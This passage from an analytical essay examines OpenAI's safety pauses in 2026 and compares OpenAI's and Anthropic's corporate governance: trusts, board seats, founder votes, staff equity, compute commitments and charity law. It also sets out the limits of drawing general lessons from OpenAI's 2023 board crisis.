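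After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took more expensive steps. It paused parts of its model training without waiting for its competitors, and in September Altman postponed the stock-market listing. Delaying the next model or access to public investors is costly for a company that expects to burn $45 billion in a year.

However much OpenAI gave up by pausing, the pause is weak evidence that it was careful, because it was under heavy pressure. Fifteen attorneys general had told it to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would slow down under such pressure. A reader who put the chance that OpenAI was careful at 31% after the leaked document would raise it only to 35%. The timing of a pause can matter more than its length. If a company paused with nobody pressing it, and 50% of careful companies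 but only 5% of careless ones would do so, the same reader would go from 31% to 82%.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what OpenAI paused because, as with the 20% pledge, they can't see how it uses its computers. A two-week gap in one kind of training might be a sacrifice, or it might fall between runs anyway.

The reaction so far has been cool. California sued after the pauses had begun, and its attorney general blamed the company's culture. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes even the appointment of the safety researcher Paul Christiano as public relations. Slovic's account of distrust would predict this, since people who already distrust an organisation find a selfish motive for its good deeds. The critics' suspicion may be correct, but it leaves OpenAI few ways to change their minds. The wider public will take longer to notice anything, if it ever does. Harris does its fieldwork early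 in the year, so the 2027 ranking will be the first to follow the breach and the pauses.

The students in Slovic's study trusted the power station more when outsiders could close it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it is part of a board that shares most of its members with the company's own. OpenAI has told California's governor that it supports requiring independent audits by law. An auditor with access to the training records could confirm a pause, or show that there had been none, and would do more for the company's credibility than another pledge. The Institute's panel asked OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would not require a new law. Altman would lose some control, and anyone could check the change by reading the next version of the company's safety framework.

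## How others use OpenAI as a precedent

People now cite OpenAI's history when they judge other laboratories, especially Anthropic, whose seven founders all came from OpenAI. They usually argue that another laboratory will run into trouble as OpenAI did because it shares some feature with OpenAI, such as directors whom investors cannot replace. This argument holds only if the feature caused OpenAI's trouble and the other laboratory shares it in the ways that mattered.

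### Toner on competition

On 29 September 2026, a radio interviewer asked Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board after voting to dismiss Altman, how seriously the company had taken safety. She replied, "This isn't just an OpenAI question," and also named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta (WBOI transcript, *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

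Toner argues that AI companies are competing to build a technology they consider inevitable and extremely powerful. All of them say they will do it properly, but a company with a rival close behind may not weigh the risks as the public would. There is also no settled science of how to build these systems safely, so the companies are improvising and outsiders have no agreed standard to check them against. In 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley had already concluded that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported.

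Toner's own testimony supports an objection to using OpenAI as a precedent. She told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the board had acted on a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Those complaints are about one man, and a rival can reply that it has a different chief executive.

The reply is incomplete, because part-time directors everywhere depend on what executives tell them. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a chief executive is honest, but they are bad at judging this. For example, senators who had talked privately with Altman in 2023 vouched for his sincerity. OpenAI's history is a good reason not to let safety depend on any one executive's word, though it isn't evidence that another executive will mislead a board.

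Toner's claim about competition needs evidence from more than one company. OpenAI's leaders may have refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power because of competition, or because they no longer believed in the team's approach. Anthropic has different leaders and a different structure, but Semafor reported that in February 2026 it also dropped a pledge, in its case to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That supports Toner's claim better than anything OpenAI did alone.

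### Weiss's advice to regulators

Gad Weiss found the formal controls of OpenAI's 2019 company fragile. He wrote his analysis mainly for policymakers deciding whether to encourage or require other laboratories to adopt such structures, and whether to step in when a company dismantles one. Weiss says a structure has to change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety, without driving away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. He thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements struggle on both counts, and advises regulators to look past the formal features to "how power is actually allocated" in each company.

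A regulator following Weiss's advice in November 2023 would have asked who could cut off OpenAI's computing power, who could hire away its staff as a group, and who stood to lose money if the chief executive left. The answers would have pointed to Microsoft, the employees and the investors in the coming share sale, who were the people who brought Altman back. A regulator who read only the bylaws would have concluded that any four directors controlled the company.

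The advice is hard to follow without legal powers. For example, the merger veto that Dario Amodei described was in a private contract. A regulator who wants to know who holds power needs the right to see such contracts.

### The case against Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects some of its directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Lawyers who worked on its design called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

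The most developed comparison with OpenAI comes from Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Jesse Fried is a law professor at Harvard and Idan Reiter a doctoral candidate there. Put together with what happened in 2023, their case runs as follows:

1. Both companies raised billions of dollars from investors who want a profit.
2. Both let people who chose themselves or their successors override those investors for the sake of humanity.
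3. At OpenAI such people used their power in 2023, and within five days investors and staff had reversed the decision.
4. Anthropic has the same conflict built in, so it risks the same kind of crisis.

Fried and Reiter worry mostly about the damage that such guardians can do to a company. Critics who care more about safety follow the same reasoning but worry that the trust will lose if it acts, or will never dare to act. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto and former policy adviser to OpenAI, had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reports that, about two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, she was asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic and said, "Yes, I think we could." She still supported the attempt.

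Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that worried investors and clients spent the weekend of the crisis asking Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and that he told all of them it couldn't. A spokesperson explained to TheWrap that Anthropic's trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and at the time it elected only one of five directors.

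The spokesperson's answer was accurate but narrow. A company's directors can normally replace its chief executive, and the trust was going to elect most of them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise describes the trust's power in Anthropic's 2026 plans as influence through board seats. The answer was also meant to calm customers and investors. People worried about safety would want to hear that the trust could stop the company from doing something dangerous, so the less power it has over the chief executive, the less the answer reassures them.

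Anthropic also guards against a repeat of OpenAI's crisis by letting shareholders remove the trust. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think the risk posed by self-appointed guardians can explain it. The lawyers who worked on the trust wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, as experience accumulated and more powerful technology called for firmer commitment. OpenAI's investors had no such vote in 2023, so they relied on pressure. A formal vote would at least take time and show how many shareholders opposed the trust. Trustees who make an unpopular decision also know that shareholders can lawfully remove them.

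### Five points of comparison

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its plans for a stock-market listing in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which makes a closer comparison possible.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic, as planned for its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Capped-profit company run by a charity | PBC in which the charity holds 26% | PBC with no charity above it |
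| Directors' duty | Mission first in everything | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere | A balance between shareholders, people affected and the public benefit |
| Who chooses directors | The charity's own board | The charity, though two-thirds of other shareholders can remove them | The trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the rest |
| Cloud suppliers | Microsoft, also the largest investor | $250 billion promised to Microsoft | $417 billion in future leases |
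| Staff | Stakes they were about to sell | Ordinary shares | A special class with votes on limited matters |

On paper, OpenAI's directors now have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's directors, whose duty Anthropic describes as a balance. The attorneys general could insist on more at OpenAI because it had started as a charity.

Anthropic's trustees, who appoint directors, elect their own successors, much as OpenAI's directors did. The pool of candidates is small enough that the two organizations draw on some of the same people. Paul Christiano, an early trustee at Anthropic, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

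The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has been less solid than it sounds. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect most of the board by September 2027, and when asked whether it did, Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, answered "Kinda". Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors were now the majority, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Dario breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. So for about five months the trust had the right to elect a majority, but its directors could not outvote the rest.

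Empty seats had the opposite effect at OpenAI, where they made it easier for the board to dismiss Altman. Anyone comparing the two boards should count the directors serving as well as the seats each side controls.

After the listing, the seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It is also using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. This confidence has some basis, since Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time, and by his own account saw Microsoft's contract undercut it. But the arrangement relies on a few executives' good intentions, which Toner warns against.

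The founders' share is not permanent. If the group that holds it includes fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is redeemed without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. About 18 months after the group first fell below three founders, the trust's majority would no longer face a founders' vote.

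*Staff equity.* OpenAI's employees had no formal say over the board, and they brought Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic will give its employees a class of shares with no financial value and votes on certain limited matters, on top of any ordinary shares they own. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a chief executive backed by his staff will have a formal way to do at Anthropic what Altman and his staff did to OpenAI's board. Employees might use their votes to defend caution, since some of them joined Anthropic because of it, but almost all of OpenAI's staff sided against the directors when a share sale was close.

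*Dependence on cloud investors.* Amazon and Google supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024. Strategic partners' shares will carry no votes after the listing, so these companies will have less formal power than an ordinary large shareholder. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it had power through the computers it supplied and the jobs it could offer OpenAI's staff.

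*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, or about 16% of that. Anthropic must keep growing or raise more money to pay its suppliers, so a trust that delayed a major product would put those payments at risk. Anthropic does have an advantage over the OpenAI of 2023, because it can use the competition between its two suppliers, Amazon and Google, to bargain with each. OpenAI has since loosened its tie to Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing in the 2025 deal, though OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion with it, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

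*Exit agreements.* OpenAI's exit agreements show what to check at another laboratory, but they aren't evidence of what that laboratory does. Jacob Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but one outspoken leaver doesn't show that the others are free to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI while Jacob Hilton, bound by his agreement, kept quiet. A fair comparison would need the text of Anthropic's standard agreement, especially whether leavers must stay silent to keep vested equity and whether they may tell anyone that the agreement exists.

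### What officials have done with the example

Officials have directed most of their complaints at OpenAI itself. Senator Grassley's 2024 letter on staff agreements, the demands fifteen attorneys general made in August 2026, and California's lawsuit all concern OpenAI's conduct, and none of them is a law. Justifying a rule for every laboratory also requires a reason to think the others would behave the same way under the same pressure. Toner and McCauley give such a reason.

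Different parts of OpenAI's history support different rules. The exit agreements support protecting whistleblowers, including those who report conduct that is legal. The unkept pledge better supports audits by someone who can see how a company allocates its computing power. The merger veto and the growing profit cap support requiring companies to disclose contracts that limit their safety promises.

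Securities law already requires some of that disclosure from companies that sell shares to the public. On 7 October loops complained that the agreements governing Anthropic's trust were secret and urged the company to publish them. Nineteen days later, investors could read about the founders' votes and the company's share classes in Anthropic's filing. OpenAI's filing is confidential, and outsiders have no comparable document while its listing is on hold.

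### Did charity law work?

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring with Not For Private Gain, draws a more hopeful lesson from 2025. OpenAI's charity managed the whole business, so the Delaware attorney general's authority over the charity extended to the company. OpenAI could not complete the restructuring against her opposition without a legal fight, and she and California's attorney general used that leverage to negotiate. The interviewer counted 20 serious requirements in the result.

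Whitmer adds that the agreements create new ways to enforce the mission. The attorneys general can now sue over the agreements. Because the company's charter puts safety first, shareholders with at least 2% of the stock could also sue directors for ignoring it, and he thinks they would have a better chance of winning than before.

This is a serious objection to the idea that formal structure counts for little. The nonprofit's board could not keep Altman out of his job in 2023, but two years later the nonprofit's legal status let officials keep it in control. Anyone following Weiss's advice to look at real power should therefore also consider the power that a legal form gives to outsiders, even when insiders can't use it.

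Whitmer has a stake in this account, since he credits campaigners like himself with giving the attorneys general "wind at their back". But he also called the result "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could remain words on paper.

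The lesson applies to few other companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not start their AI work inside a charity, so no attorney general can bargain with them in this way. Founders who watched OpenAI's negotiations may also conclude that it is safer not to start as a charity. When California sued OpenAI in 2026, it relied on consumer and nuisance law, which a state can use against any company.

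### Did the structure fail commercially?

Others think OpenAI shows that putting safety above investors is bad for business. Fried and Reiter call the tension in companies that do this "potentially unmanageable", and Fried argues that turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation did not remove it. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever installed guardians of this kind inside a for-profit business. One failed spectacularly, OpenAI "melted down once", and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

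OpenAI's lawyers gave this view some support when they told California that the capped structure had put investors off. But by the time of Musk's trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and Reuters, in the article KSL carried, expected the listing to value the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors may dislike these structures, but they have still invested in companies that have them. Weiss's narrower claim, that the costs are too high for most AI start-ups, is consistent with this evidence, because few start-ups are in such demand.

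The high valuations don't show that safety and profit are compatible either. Investors might pay so much because they expect the guardians to act sensibly, or because they expect them never to act. After November 2023 the second belief was reasonable. The share price would be much the same in both cases, so a safety advocate can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's trust would work.

### Reasoning from one case

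People often draw opposite lessons from the same five days in November 2023. Those who fear that overseers will wreck a company point to the board's dismissal of Altman on Friday, while those who think overseers are too weak point out that the board gave in and agreed to bring him back the following Tuesday.

The outcome of OpenAI's crisis also had several possible causes, and one case can't show which of them decided it. The directors accused Altman of not being candid without giving an example, Microsoft could offer everyone a job, employees were about to sell shares, and Altman was unusually well connected. Anthropic shares only some of these conditions.

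A simple calculation shows how little one failure reveals about a general rate. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such guardians fail and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one failure in one case, the chance that the true rate is below *r* is *r*². The middle 90% of the possibilities then runs from

√0.05 ≈ 22% to √0.95 ≈ 97%

With two failures in two cases, *r*² becomes *r*³ and the range becomes 37% to 98%. Even that range assumes the second case is comparable. Fried and Reiter's example, Ben & Jerry's, was a dispute between an ice-cream maker's independent board and its corporate owner. No rival could have hired the company's whole staff over a weekend to carry on the same work.

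OpenAI is also easier to criticise than its competitors because people know more about it. Musk's lawsuit put its former directors and executives under oath and made their memos public. Anthropic, Google and Meta have not been through a similar trial, so comparisons based on public information will tend to make OpenAI look worse than it would if all four had been examined as closely.
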